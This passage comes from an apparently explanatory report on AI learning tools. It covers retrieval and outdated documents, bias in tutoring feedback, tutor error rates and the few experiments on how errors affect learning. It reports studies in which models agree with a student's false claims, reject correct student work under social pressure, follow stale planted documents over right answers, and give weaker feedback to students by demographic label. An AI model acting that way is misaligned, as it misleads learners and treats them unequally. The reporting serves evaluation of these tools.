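The choice of search engine also made a large difference. GPT-5.4 scored 70% with OpenAI's own search, but only 41% with Tavily and 36% with DuckDuckGo, both lower than the 49% it scored with no search. A school product that connects a good model to a weaker search engine could therefore do worse than the model alone, at least on hard questions. Without the high reasoning setting, GPT-5.4's score with OpenAI's search fell from 70% to 44%.

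Hu and colleagues did not test any model as new as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which would probably do better. The closest available result for a newer model is GPT-5.6 Luna's 93.5%, but that was on much easier questions.

### When an old document overrides a right answer

Retrieval can also make a model wrong when it would otherwise have been right. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases where official advice or rules had changed: 100 in law, 87 in medicine, 70 in online platform policies and 60 in software. They first asked the model about each case without a document, then repeated the questions it had answered correctly with a short statement of the old advice in the prompt.

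On the medical questions, a small Llama model abandoned 30% of its right answers when given the old advice, and a small Qwen model abandoned 37%. When the researchers added the instruction "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation", the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Larger models were no safer in medicine. With the instruction, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model abandoned 58 of 64 right answers. In a separate stress test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83. On software questions, models abandoned a smaller share of their right answers, from 17% to 35% across four models.

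The higher figures came from prompts that told the model to follow the document, so it was only doing what it was asked, but the 30% and 37% came from prompts with no such instruction. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar shift toward outdated answers in an older test set that supplies a passage with each question. Without the passages, a small Qwen model matched the current facts slightly more often than the outdated answer key, but with them it matched the outdated key 12 points more often. Following documents is still usually useful. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied current medical advice instead of outdated advice, it corrected 97% to 100% of the mistakes that six models had made without it.

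Putting dates on documents helped little. For 50 of the changes in advice, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document and moved only the date of the question, from before the change to after it. The new date changes the right answer, but the largest Qwen model changed its answer in only 6 cases and the largest Llama model in 7. Once the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen changed its answer in all 50 cases and Llama in 47.

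### Tutors restricted to course materials

Schools can narrow retrieval by using a tutor that searches only documents chosen by the teacher and is instructed to base its answers on them. Reddit threads and web pages that almost match the question can't mislead this tutor, its answers are more likely to use the course's terms and methods, and students can open the passage behind an answer. If the materials are current, the results from Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model will nearly always follow them, even where its training data are older.

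A tutor restricted to a teacher's materials can give outdated answers when those materials are old. Suppose an astronomy teacher uploads slides from 2024 that give Saturn 146 moons. A general chatbot could search the web for a later figure, but the restricted tutor can't. Its instruction to follow the slides also closely resembles the one that roughly doubled the error rate in the medical experiment. The tutor will probably answer 146, even if its underlying model learned a newer number in training. A student who checks the source will find the same number on the teacher's slide, and the teacher may believe it too. Once someone notices the error, it is easy to fix, since correcting one file should correct all later answers.

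Evidence from real courses is encouraging but doesn't settle whether web search keeps answers current. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (*Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants*, 2025) studied an assistant built on GPT-4 in three computer science courses at the Colorado School of Mines in spring 2024. The assistant typically retrieved the two passages most similar to the student's question from materials educators had selected. In 600 sampled conversations, the researchers judged 92% of the responses correct and helpful, 5.5% unhelpful and 2.2% wrong.

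Nearly half of the wrong responses contained calculation errors, and the others contained conceptual errors. One of these misinterpreted the formula for the average time a computer takes to fetch data from memory. Good course materials don't prevent mistakes like these. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the assistant. Introductory programming and operating systems change slowly, so the study couldn't reveal much about outdated answers.

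The date experiment suggests a simple precaution. Teachers could label a document with both the date they wrote it and the date it stops applying. This would work for tax rates or an exam syllabus, which often have a known end date. It wouldn't work for moon counts, because nobody knows when astronomers will announce the next moon.

### How much of the problem remains

Search cut Luna's error rate on ordinary facts that have changed from 77% to 6.5%, and GPT-5.4's error rate on the hard questions from 51% to 30%. Both comparisons are rough, since the first leaves out questions that Luna declined to answer and the second relies on a partly outdated answer key. Most school questions about recent changes are probably closer to the ordinary facts than to the hard questions, so a cutoff date matters much less for a student whose chatbot searches well than for one whose tool has no search or reads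 only old files. The outdated answers that remain may be harder to doubt because they often come with a link.

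## How does bias in training data reach students?

Bias in training data can reach students in three ways. The data contain little about some people and places, so models leave them out or get them wrong. The data also link groups with traits, such as girls with feelings, and a chatbot can repeat those links when it comments on an essay. And if a prompt mentions that a student is poor, Black or disabled, the model may base its teaching on that label rather than on the individual student.

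Web search helps much less with bias than with outdated facts such as moon counts. A search can find a page with the newer number, but no web page records that a teacher's last forty AI-written history lessons included hardly any women.

### Missing people and places

Chatbots tend to produce the most probable text, so people and topics with little coverage in the training data can appear even less often in chatbots' answers. If 80 of every 100 lessons on the American Revolution in the training data ask students to read the pamphleteer Thomas Paine, and 20 ask them to read the playwright Mercy Otis Warren, a chatbot may suggest Warren in far fewer than 20% of the lessons it writes.

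Answers also get worse on topics that the training data barely cover. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a test in which models ranked American holidays accurately but did much worse on cultural events in Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. The review also reports that models often mix up the histories of separate indigenous peoples. A student writing about Thanksgiving is therefore more likely to get accurate answers than one writing about a harvest festival in Ghana, who may get a fabricated answer.

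An AI answer can leave out a point of view even if every sentence in it is accurate. *Insidious by Design* (2026) argues that a student who asks a chatbot about African development is more likely to get the World Bank's framework than the work of Walter Rodney or Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni, two critics of colonialism. The claim is plausible, though it is an argument rather than a measurement. Bias can also affect mathematics lessons. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *Investigating Bias*, note that models often default to Western names, foods and places when they work in Arabic, so a teacher in Cairo may get word problems about people and meals her students don't know.

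History is especially prone to bias because countries disagree about what happened. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), which covers the views of the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union, warns against using models for historical analysis without thorough research on their bias. Its test data come partly from Wikipedia and leave out the Global South, so a test for bias can have the same gaps as the models it tests.

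### What 310 lesson plans left out

The fullest school evidence on omission is the Massachusetts civics study described in *Civic Education in the Age of AI* (Trust, Maloy and colleagues, 2025). Klein drew on this study in reporting that only about a quarter of AI-written lesson plans had any multicultural content. The researchers asked ten local history teachers how they would request a lesson plan, and most wrote one short, broad prompt. In August 2024, the researchers used similar prompts, giving the chatbots little more than the name of each curriculum standard. They then divided the 310 plans into 2,230 activities and rated every activity twice.

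In one rating, Trust and colleagues used Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks thinking skills from remembering, understanding and applying up to analysing, evaluating and creating. They ignored the verbs the chatbots used, because many activities that told students to "analyze" something only required them to explain it. They rated 45% of activities as remembering, 21% as understanding and 24% as applying. Only about 10% reached the top three levels, and about a third of those were homework or optional extensions. Asking for a "highly interactive" plan made little difference.

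The other rating used education researcher James Banks's four-level scale for how lessons treat diverse groups. At the lowest level, a lesson only mentions a famous person or a holiday. At the second, it adds material about a group without changing the main story. At the third, it presents events as different groups experienced them, and at the fourth, students take action on a social problem. An activity needed a specific example to count, so the phrase "civil rights" alone wasn't enough.

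By this standard, 94% of the activities had no multicultural content. Nearly all the others were at the second level, one was at the third and none was at the fourth. This fits with Klein's figure of a quarter, because each plan had about seven activities and one or two were enough for the plan to count. One ChatGPT plan, for a lesson on equal protection by race, gender and disability, named no women's rights or disability rights activists and left out the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, the main US law on disability rights.

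That plan clearly failed at its own subject. The 94% figure is harder to judge because it includes icebreakers and activities about the structure of local government, and people will disagree about how many of those should mention a particular group. The chatbots might also have included women writers if a teacher had asked for them. Trust and colleagues cite research that found similar gaps on Teachers Pay Teachers, a website where teachers sell lessons, so the chatbots may have learned these gaps from similar lessons.

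### Changing "he" to "she"

A model can also respond to associations in a student's writing when nobody has told it anything about the student. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, tested this by changing the gender of the people described in 600 real school essays. They swapped male words for female ones in half of the essays and did the reverse in the other half. In one essay, a friend who dreamed of being a cowboy now dreamed of being a cowgirl. Six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then commented on both versions of each essay.

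Du and colleagues compared the comments using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of 3,072 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The distance between two comments is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between their lists, so it is zero when the lists point the same way. The researchers shuffled the comments between the two groups 5,000 times to find out what average distance chance would produce.

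Replacing male words with female ones in essays changed the feedback from all six models more than chance would explain, though the effect was small, a little under 0.3 standard deviations. The reverse swap had no clear effect in any model. Some of the change could come from comments that quote the replaced words, but then the reverse swap should have produced it too. Resubmitting unchanged essays made a negligible difference to the feedback.

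The comments on the female versions tended to be chattier and more personal. In its feedback on one original essay, a small Llama model wrote that the student "demonstrates a basic understanding" of writing conventions. After the swap, it wrote "you've done a fantastic job". Neither remark is false, and a teacher could have written either.

Stating the student's gender had a less consistent effect. The prompt described the writer as John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school or Alex at a mixed one. This changed the feedback from three of the models, but not from Gemini 2.5 Pro or the two DeepSeek models. Du and colleagues suggest that some models have safeguards against bias from stated gender. If so, they don't extend to gendered words in the essay itself, such as "she."

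### The same essay under different labels

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) studied what happens when the prompt does describe the student. They used 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, half on compulsory community service and half on whether aliens built a face-shaped hill on Mars. They asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama) to comment on each essay in the role of a middle school English teacher. The researchers kept the essays the same and added a single sentence to the prompt, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is White".

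Tan and colleagues then looked for words that were more common under one label than another. They scored each word by the logarithm of the ratio between its odds in the two sets of comments. If "powerful" makes up 20 of every 10,000 words in one set and 5 of every 10,000 in the other, the ratio is about 4 and the score is about 1.4. Rare words can differ a lot by chance, so the method pulls their scores towards zero. They kept only words that occurred at least 30 times and whose score was more than 1.96 times its standard error. The table gives some of the words that met both criteria in more than one model.

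| Label in the prompt | Compared with | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | great, excellent, powerful | evidence, claim, unclear |
| Hispanic | White | cultural, family, English | evidence, claim, counterargument |
| Female | Male | love, wonderful, empathy | specific, explain, data |
| English language learner | No label | spelling, vocabulary, mistake | evidence, argument, reasoning |
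| Learning disability | No label | great, shorter, simpler | reasoning, analysis, argument |
| Low-achieving | High-achieving | error, correct, unclear | excellent, compelling, potential |

Students with most of these labels got more praise and less criticism of their arguments, but low achievers got more correction and less praise. Comments for English learners, and many for Hispanic students, concentrated on spelling and grammar, although the essays were identical and the prompt did not describe their English as weak. A student who is told that her story is powerful has less to work on than one who is told that her second claim needs evidence.

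To measure how strongly each label affected the comments, Tan and colleagues calculated what share of the words came from that label's top 20. The share rose from 1.0% without the label to 2.9% with it for "Black", and from 4.9% to 8.7% for "English language learner". The researchers had chosen the words because their use differed in these same comments, so some increase was bound to appear, and the figures probably overstate the effect.

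When the researchers gave only a name, such as Lakisha, Juan or Emily, some of the same language appeared, but much less often and less consistently. This matters because teachers may rarely type a student's race into a chatbot. Tan and colleagues reply that companies sell personalisation as a benefit and that schools may connect feedback tools to systems that already hold students' records. A tool could then pass the label to the model without the teacher typing it. They think some adaptation may be better than none, but they want developers to state how their tools adapt, which most currently don't.

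### Simpler explanations for poorer students

In Tan's study, the labels changed the content and tone of the feedback. Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Disadvantage*, instead measured how complex the language of the models' explanations was. They wrote full profiles of 100 Indian and 100 American fictional university students. The Indian profiles included caste, income, disability, type of college and medium of instruction (the language the student was taught in at school). Four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, explained mathematics and science problems to these students. In a separate task, the models chose among five ready-made explanations of different difficulty.

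For the explanations that the models wrote, the measure was the average of three readability formulas, which estimate the US school grade needed to read a text. One of them, the Flesch-Kincaid formula, is

grade level = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59.

The gap between the most privileged and the most disadvantaged profiles reached 2.55 grade levels. It was slightly larger within the Indian Institutes of Technology, India's elite engineering colleges, where students from schools that taught in Hindi or a regional language got explanations 2.62 to 2.64 grade levels simpler than those given to students from English-medium schools.

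A single trait usually made much less difference. On problems from the Indian engineering entrance exam, GPT-4o-mini's explanations averaged 11.1 for high-income Indian students and 10.7 for low-income ones. The gap between American students with and without a disability was about 0.8. Differences by race and caste alone were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. The gaps grew when students had several disadvantages, so an audit that changes one trait at a time could miss the largest gaps.

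However, the formulas measure language, not teaching. An explanation with 20-word sentences and 1.5 syllables per word gets a Flesch-Kincaid score of 9.9. Breaking the same words into 12-word sentences lowers the score to 6.8 without changing the physics. Averaged over the three formulas, the drop is about 2.4 levels, nearly all of the 2.55.

Gupta and colleagues print in full two of Qwen's explanations of a problem about a lamp and a capacitor connected to an alternating current. The explanation for a wealthy man at an elite college had a readability score of 18.7 and reached an answer. The one for a poor, disabled man from a rural area scored 8.4, began with definitions and hit the study's length limit before reaching an answer. Both explanations wrongly subtract the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 to get 100 volts across the capacitor. The correct figure is about 173, because the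 two voltages peak at different times. The readability score doesn't measure correctness, so the privileged student's explanation was rated more advanced even though it was wrong.

Gupta and colleagues object that the models inferred a need for simpler English from a profile with no information about what the student could do. They make no claim about which level of complexity is best, and accept that simpler English may help students who are still learning the language.

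### Is the training data to blame?

None of these studies tested the role of training data directly by changing a model's data and measuring the effect. The evidence that the data causes the bias is mainly that AI output resembles teachers' work. The AI lesson plans leave out much of what teachers' own lessons leave out. The AI comments on essays overpraise minority students and hold back criticism from them, as researchers have found human teachers tend to do. Gupta and colleagues also found broadly similar patterns in all four of their models, but three of those come from OpenAI, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. They leave open whether the cause is shared data, similar later training or common design choices.

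The prompts probably explain part of the gaps. Tan and colleagues asked for feedback that would "best address the student's needs", and the prompt in the Indian and American study called for an explanation suited to the student's "background and learning level". The models had only the label to work from, plus the essay in Tan's study. A human tutor following the same instructions might also have used the label to guess what the student needed.

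In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) tested how much this guessing depends on missing information. They asked six newer models, including GPT-5.2, to act as school counsellors and answer multiple-choice questions about students, such as how ambitious a future to expect for them. Each answer had a score from 1 to 4. They measured bias as the average score with a label, such as "a low-income student", minus the average for "a student".

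In graduation planning, students labelled only as low-income scored 0.59 below the unlabelled student, and those labelled only as affluent scored 0.39 above. Across all groups, the average bias was 0.19 when descriptions were vague and 0.07 when they included figures such as grades and attendance. Schools can apply this result by giving a tool a student's recent marks and leaving out her family's income.

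Some of the biases also contradicted the usual stereotypes. Black female students, for example, got more ambitious college recommendations than the unlabelled student, although research on human teachers has tended to find the opposite. Later training to avoid racism might have caused this, but Adamczyk and colleagues didn't test that. They found large differences between models, with very little bias in GPT-5.2, and conclude that bias may reflect developers' training choices rather than an unavoidable property of language models.

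*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that later training matters. It compared five AI tutors, including a small Qwen model and a version of the same model trained further with rewards for good tutoring. These two share the same original training data, but the extra training changed where the bias appeared without removing it. Newer or stronger models weren't reliably fairer. The smallest model was the most consistent, while the other four, including GPT-5 mini, all had wide gaps.

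This study also partly answers the objection that simpler wording can be good teaching. It scored whether the tutor spotted mistakes, avoided giving away the answer and offered a useful next step, so the gaps it found are in teaching, not only in vocabulary. But the student was another language model following fixed instructions, and real students might have responded differently. Labels for immigration and first language also produced larger gaps than those for income, whereas income was one of the strongest influences in both the counselling study and the Indian and American one.

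Some omissions come from company rules rather than training data. In the civics study, Gemini produced no lesson plans for seven of the standards, including some on elections and political protest, at a time when Google was restricting its answers about elections. A class that relied on Gemini alone would have missed those lessons.

The training data probably supply most of the associations, while prompts and later training affect how strongly they appear. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or the latest Claude models, though the low bias in GPT-5.2 is a reason to expect some improvement. But GPT-5.2 was tested on multiple-choice questions, and a model that answers those fairly could still write warmer but less substantive comments for girls.

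### Why a single reply looks reasonable

Bias is harder for a teacher to detect than an invented journal article, which one search can expose, because most signs of bias are in the replies other students got. "Your personal story is powerful!" is a good comment on an essay, and is a problem only if white students who submit the same essay get comments on their evidence instead.

The bias in GPT-4o-mini's explanations is hard to notice. Explanations for high-income Indian students were on average 0.43 grade levels more complex than those for low-income students, but individual explanations varied so much that this gap was only 0.21 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen explanation for a high-income student is more complex than one for a low-income student only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. A researcher needs about 15.7 ÷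 d² explanations from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, or roughly 360 per group here. Asking the tool identical questions under both income labels would reduce that number, but a teacher with 30 students who ask different questions has no realistic chance of finding the pattern.

Comparing two replies can also mislead. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy (2026) submitted a third-grader's story to ChatGPT twice, with prompts that differed only in whether they called the student "White" or "Black." The "White" student got 1 point out of 2 for "several" errors, and the "Black" student got 0 for "numerous" ones. Either assessment looks reasonable alone, and Hardy points out that a teacher may only generate one. But the same paper shows that adding a blank space to a prompt can produce a very different text, so a single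 pair can't show whether the difference came from racial bias or chance. The lower score for the "Black" student also conflicts with the essay study, where Black students got more praise.

Bias is sometimes visible in a single reply. In the essay study, GPT-3.5 wrote to a student that volunteering could benefit "girls like us", and Qwen described its simpler physics explanation as being for "a student from a rural area". A teacher can also notice when a lesson omits something its title calls for, such as the main disability law in a lesson on disability rights. Finding out how often supervisors notice such problems takes experiments.

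To find less obvious bias, someone has to compare many replies, for instance in an audit before a school buys the tool. A teacher who carefully reads each comment and approves it on its merits could still pass on all of the bias that Tan and colleagues measured.

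## How often are AI learning tools wrong, and what do wrong answers do to learning?

Measured error rates for AI learning tools range from about one reply in a thousand to more than one in three. The best current models rarely fail on textbook problems. Error rates are higher for weaker models, in real classrooms, and when researchers count misleading answers as well as false ones. How the mistakes affect learning is less clear, because researchers have run only a few experiments, mostly in maths.

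### Textbook problems

*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026), one of the most recent comparisons, tested thirteen models on 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars that hold up many bridges and roofs. Engineering students learn to calculate the force in each bar in an introductory course. The problems have exact answers, and the researchers solved each one by two independent methods before using it.

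GPT-6 Astra solved 97% of the problems. GPT-5.6 Luna, the free ChatGPT default, solved 64.5%, so it made about twelve times as many errors.

The researchers also gave each model a correct solution from a student who insisted it was wrong. The student said that friends, the professor and the textbook's answer key all had a different result, and asked where the mistake was. Here are the results for nine of the models.

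| Model | Problems solved | Correct student work confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.5% | 76.0% |

GLM-5.3-Flash rejected the student's correct work on half of the problems it had solved itself, while Gemini 4 Argon did so on only 1.6%. The test is harsh, since a professor and an answer key are good evidence and might make a human tutor doubt the work too. Apostolakis and colleagues also didn't test the same correct work with neutral wording, so some models might have rejected it anyway. But students who doubt a right answer are especially likely to ask for a second opinion, and some of these models would convince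 them it is wrong.

The models were much better at finding real mistakes. When a solution contained one planted error and the student asked only whether the work was correct, they identified the faulty step in 90% to 100% of cases. The solutions were neatly typed, and the error was almost always in the first or second step. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) reports weaker results for tutoring conversations. Four models, including ChatGPT 5.5 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.6, noticed the student's mistake at least 91.5% of the time but located it in only 72.5% to 78% of cases. These results were scored by an automated evaluator, which can also make mistakes.

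According to *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), models also tend to treat a correct answer as a sign of correct reasoning, so they can miss errors in a pupil's method. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is right. A tutor that looks only at the answer will approve the method, and the pupil may then wrongly simplify 13/34 to 1/4 by crossing out the threes.

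Accuracy has improved quickly. Apostolakis and colleagues cite an evaluation in which GPT-4 correctly answered only 14% of the statics questions from an engineering exam. In 2024, MindShift's *Researchers Combat AI Hallucinations in Math* described a Berkeley study in which ChatGPT got about a third of algebra and statistics problems wrong. Asking each question ten times and taking the most common answer nearly eliminated errors in algebra but left a 13% error rate in statistics.

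### A tutor in a real classroom

A tutor also has to work out what a student has done, which is harder than solving a typed problem. Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026), in *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, studied 23 German children aged 9 to 13 who were learning Scratch, a language for building programs from coloured blocks. In December 2025 the children spoke to a Gemini 2.5 voice model that could see their screens. Of its 1,170 replies about the task, 17% contained a central factual error and another 19% were imprecise or misleading. For example, it told one child to look for the orange "repeat" block among the blue blocks.

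A month earlier, one of the researchers had tested the tutor in a quiet room, using a studio microphone and 24 programs that each contained one planted mistake. The rate of factual errors was similar, at 15%. But when there was a mistake to discuss, the tutor missed it in 16% of its replies in the quiet room and 62% in the classroom. The children in the classroom gave short answers and interrupted, and their microphones picked up other voices. Jacobs and colleagues couldn't tell which of these mattered most, and Google had also updated the model between the two tests.

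The 62% is a share of replies, and the tutor can miss the same mistake in several replies, so the share of mistakes it never noticed could be much lower. The model is also about a year old, and a newer one would probably do better. But the gap between the two settings is a reason to doubt that any model's score on typed problems will hold in a room full of ten-year-olds.

### What counts as an error

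In January 2024, 70 students in a statistics course at LMU Munich took an online mock exam, and GPT-4 commented on their answers. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) reports that 167 of the 2,389 comments, or 6.99%, contained at least one error, although the lecturers had given the model correct solutions. The researchers checked every comment and counted as an error anything that might mislead or confuse a first-term student, including stray English words in German feedback, so a narrower definition would give a lower rate.

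The error rate also varied widely between students and questions. GPT-4's comments contained an error 11% of the time when the student's answer was wrong, compared with 2.6% when it was right, so the students who most needed help got the least reliable feedback. GPT-4 made no errors on 13 of the 38 questions, while two questions accounted for 64 of its 167 errors. In one of those two, it treated a yes-or-no variable, whether a household has children, as the number of children.

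A tool's measured error rate also depends on what is counted and what material the tool is given. *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students* (Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 70 multiple-choice questions written for a university course. Each question had four options, and more than one could be correct. Averaged over twelve versions of the prompt, the model judged 91.2% of the options correctly but got only 71.3% of the questions completely right. That gap is about what one would expect if errors on the four options were independent, since 0.912⁴ ≈ 0.69. Adding the lecture slides to the prompt raised the average share of completely right answers from 58% to 85%.

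Faulty tests can also inflate error rates, as outdated answer keys did for web search. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined 152 model answers that had been marked wrong on three public physics tests. The test or its marking was at fault in 148 cases, and the model was wrong in the other four. Such faults distort error rates most for strong models, because they make few real errors.

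An AI tutor can also do harm by agreeing too readily. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (Tio, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026) examined how often tutors affirmed a student's false statement or failed to correct it. In one sample conversation, the student claims that Pythagoras's theorem gives the perimeter of any triangle from two of its sides, and the tutor replies, "That's a great insight!" Another language model played the student, and GPT-4.1 counted between 0.27 and 1.47 such errors per 1,000 words in six small models.

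Tio and colleagues blame training that rewards tutors for being encouraging, which is plausible, but their figures don't show it. The two models with no tutor training had the highest rates of these errors, though each rate is based on a single error in fewer than 900 words. The most reliable rate is for SocraticLM, a model trained for tutoring, which made 83 of these errors in about 135,000 words, or about one every 1,600 words.

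### A school year of answers

A student who asks an AI tool 20 questions on each of 180 school days asks 3,600 questions a year. At an error rate of 0.1%, about the rate of factual errors in a supervised tutoring trial by Google and the maths platform Eedi, she would get three or four wrong answers. At 7%, the Munich rate, she would get 252.

If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer in a day is 1 − (1 − r)²⁰, where r is the error rate. This is 2% at the lower rate, or about one day every ten school weeks, and 77% at the higher rate, or most days.

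The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the Munich researchers counted confusing comments as well as false ones. Real errors also come in clusters, so a student who spends an evening on a topic her tool often gets wrong could see ten errors that night and then none for weeks.

No More Marking, a British assessment company, puts the error rates of textbooks and older tutoring programs at or close to zero. By that standard, even a 0.1% error rate is not especially good, though a textbook can't answer a question its authors didn't foresee.

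### Experiments with wrong explanations

Two experiments on maths learners suggest that wrong explanations do less damage than one might expect. In the first, *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), participants practised high-school maths problems with different kinds of help, then answered similar questions without help. Those who saw explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers learned more than those who saw only the correct answer, but less than those who saw correct explanations.

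The likely reason is that an arithmetic slip leaves the method intact. In the earlier example of a price cut by 20% and then raised by 20%, an explanation that multiplies 0.8 by 1.2 and gets 0.98 is wrong but can still teach a student to multiply. An explanation that adds −20% and +20% to get zero teaches a false rule. Kumar and colleagues conclude only that "certain types of errors" may do less harm than people had thought.

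In the second experiment in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to one of four groups for twelve maths problems. One group got feedback that was always correct, one got feedback with errors half the time, one got feedback that always contained errors, and one got no feedback. The researchers measured learning by asking the same questions before and after each lesson.

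Learners who got feedback improved more than those who got none, whether the feedback was always correct or always wrong. The always-wrong group also spent more time on the task and reported more confusion than the group without feedback. The more errors the feedback contained, the less accurate learners thought it was. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners noticed something was wrong and thought harder as a result.

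This result gives schools little reassurance. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no clear gain over the group with no feedback. It may be harder to stay on guard when half of the feedback is right, or a group of about 63 people may have been too small to show a gain. Feedback from a real tool is much more like what this group received than like feedback that is always wrong, and nobody in the experiment got feedback that was wrong 7% of the time. Because the test used the same questions twice, it also couldn't show whether learners could solve new problems.

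A newer study casts some doubt on Kumar and colleagues' comparison. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) taught 400 American adults to write equations for problems about fences. All of them had failed a similar question at the start. Those who got an explanation after each attempt, either a general one or one Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote about their own mistake, did not reliably outperform those who saw only the correct equation. If a good explanation adds so little for beginners, then a wrong explanation that falls between a good one and the correct equation alone also adds little.

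A fourth group in the same study chatted with an AI tutor that asked guiding questions after each mistake. These participants corrected 131 of their 206 errors (64%) during the chat. On new problems like the ones they had practised, they scored 9 percentage points higher than the groups that got explanations, though they did no better on the other test questions. Within the group, people who corrected more of their errors also scored higher, but that may be because quicker learners were better at both.

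The learners in that chat made the errors themselves, and the researchers had given the tutor the right equation. The result supports letting students struggle with their mistakes, but it doesn't show that misleading them would help. When researchers planted errors in a chatbot's answers, they found that people learned less.

### When an error is harmless, useful or lasting

Some errors in the Munich exam feedback were nearly harmless. Ten students correctly wrote that households spend 0.3021 euros more on holidays for each extra euro of income, but the feedback described their answer as wrong and gave the correct figure as 30 cents. In another comment, GPT-4 referred to birds and fish, which were not in the question about cat and dog owners. Most students will notice such mistakes and lose only a little time or patience, although Herklotz and colleagues point out that a student who was unsure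 of her answer could still be misled.

An error can be useful if the student notices it and then finds the right answer. That takes some knowledge of the subject, and Steinbach and colleagues found that learners who knew more at the start were better at recognising inaccurate feedback. It also takes time and something to check against, such as a worked example or a program that fails to run. A student who notices the error but can't resolve it may end up confused.

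Plausible mistakes about a concept new to the student are the most likely to last. Herklotz and colleagues worry about well-phrased explanations that "silently" introduce wrong ideas. Eight of the Munich comments, for instance, blurred the difference between categories with an order, such as school grades, and categories without one, such as eye colour. A student who accepts this mistake can carry it into every later statistics course until an exam or a teacher exposes it, and it becomes harder to unlearn if she uses it often without being corrected.

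The idea that wrong answers have a lasting effect on learning is mostly conjecture. MindShift raised the concern that children could memorise wrong solutions that are "hard to unlearn", but none of these experiments followed learners for months. Asher and colleagues tested learners straight after the lesson, and Steinbach and colleagues list long-term effects as a question for future research.

### How thin the evidence is

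The wider research on AI and learning doesn't fill the gap. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a March 2026 Stanford review by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, found only 20 papers with strong evidence of cause and effect. Many studies tested adults, lasted as little as 20 minutes and measured only short-term results. None of the high-quality studies of students took place in an American school.

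The number of papers that can test cause and effect has grown since then. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), the November update of the review, counts 52. The collection it draws on held 1,686 papers by the end of June, according to Walker, Fesler and colleagues, so these make up about 3% of it. Five of the new studies of students took place in American schools. The reviewers still warn against generalising broadly from the findings.

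*Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026), published in Education Week, reported mixed findings on how AI affects learning. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. A trial that compares students with and without an AI tool can't isolate the harm done by the tool's errors, because the result combines that harm with the tool's other effects.

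Pooling many weak studies doesn't solve the problem. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 papers that combined earlier studies of AI in education. All 39 had reached positive conclusions, but the audit found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed.

No experiment appears to have given students outdated or biased material and then measured what they learned. Kumar and Steinbach and their colleagues tested mistakes in maths, which a careful learner can often catch by redoing the calculation. A student can't check an outdated count of a planet's moons that way and has no reason to be confused by it, so the extra thinking that may have helped Steinbach's learners would probably never start.

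Measuring the effect of biased material would require a different test. Students could get full marks on a test about an American Revolution lesson that mentions no women, because the questions would cover only what the lesson contained. Researchers would have to ask a broader question, such as who took part in the Revolution, and compare the answers with those of students who had a fuller lesson.

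## Do students notice wrong answers?

In the experiments so far, learners new to a subject miss most of an AI tool's wrong answers, while students who know the subject catch most of them when asked to judge a finished solution. Schoolwork probably resembles the first situation more often, since students tend to ask about things they don't yet know.

### Planted errors in a statistics lesson

For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics their participants were learning. Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an announcement from the institute where Li teaches, describes the set-up. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems on a site like those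 of online courses. They could use the chatbot as much as they liked, and also had an online textbook and search engines. They could report a problem with a button under every response, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage reports.

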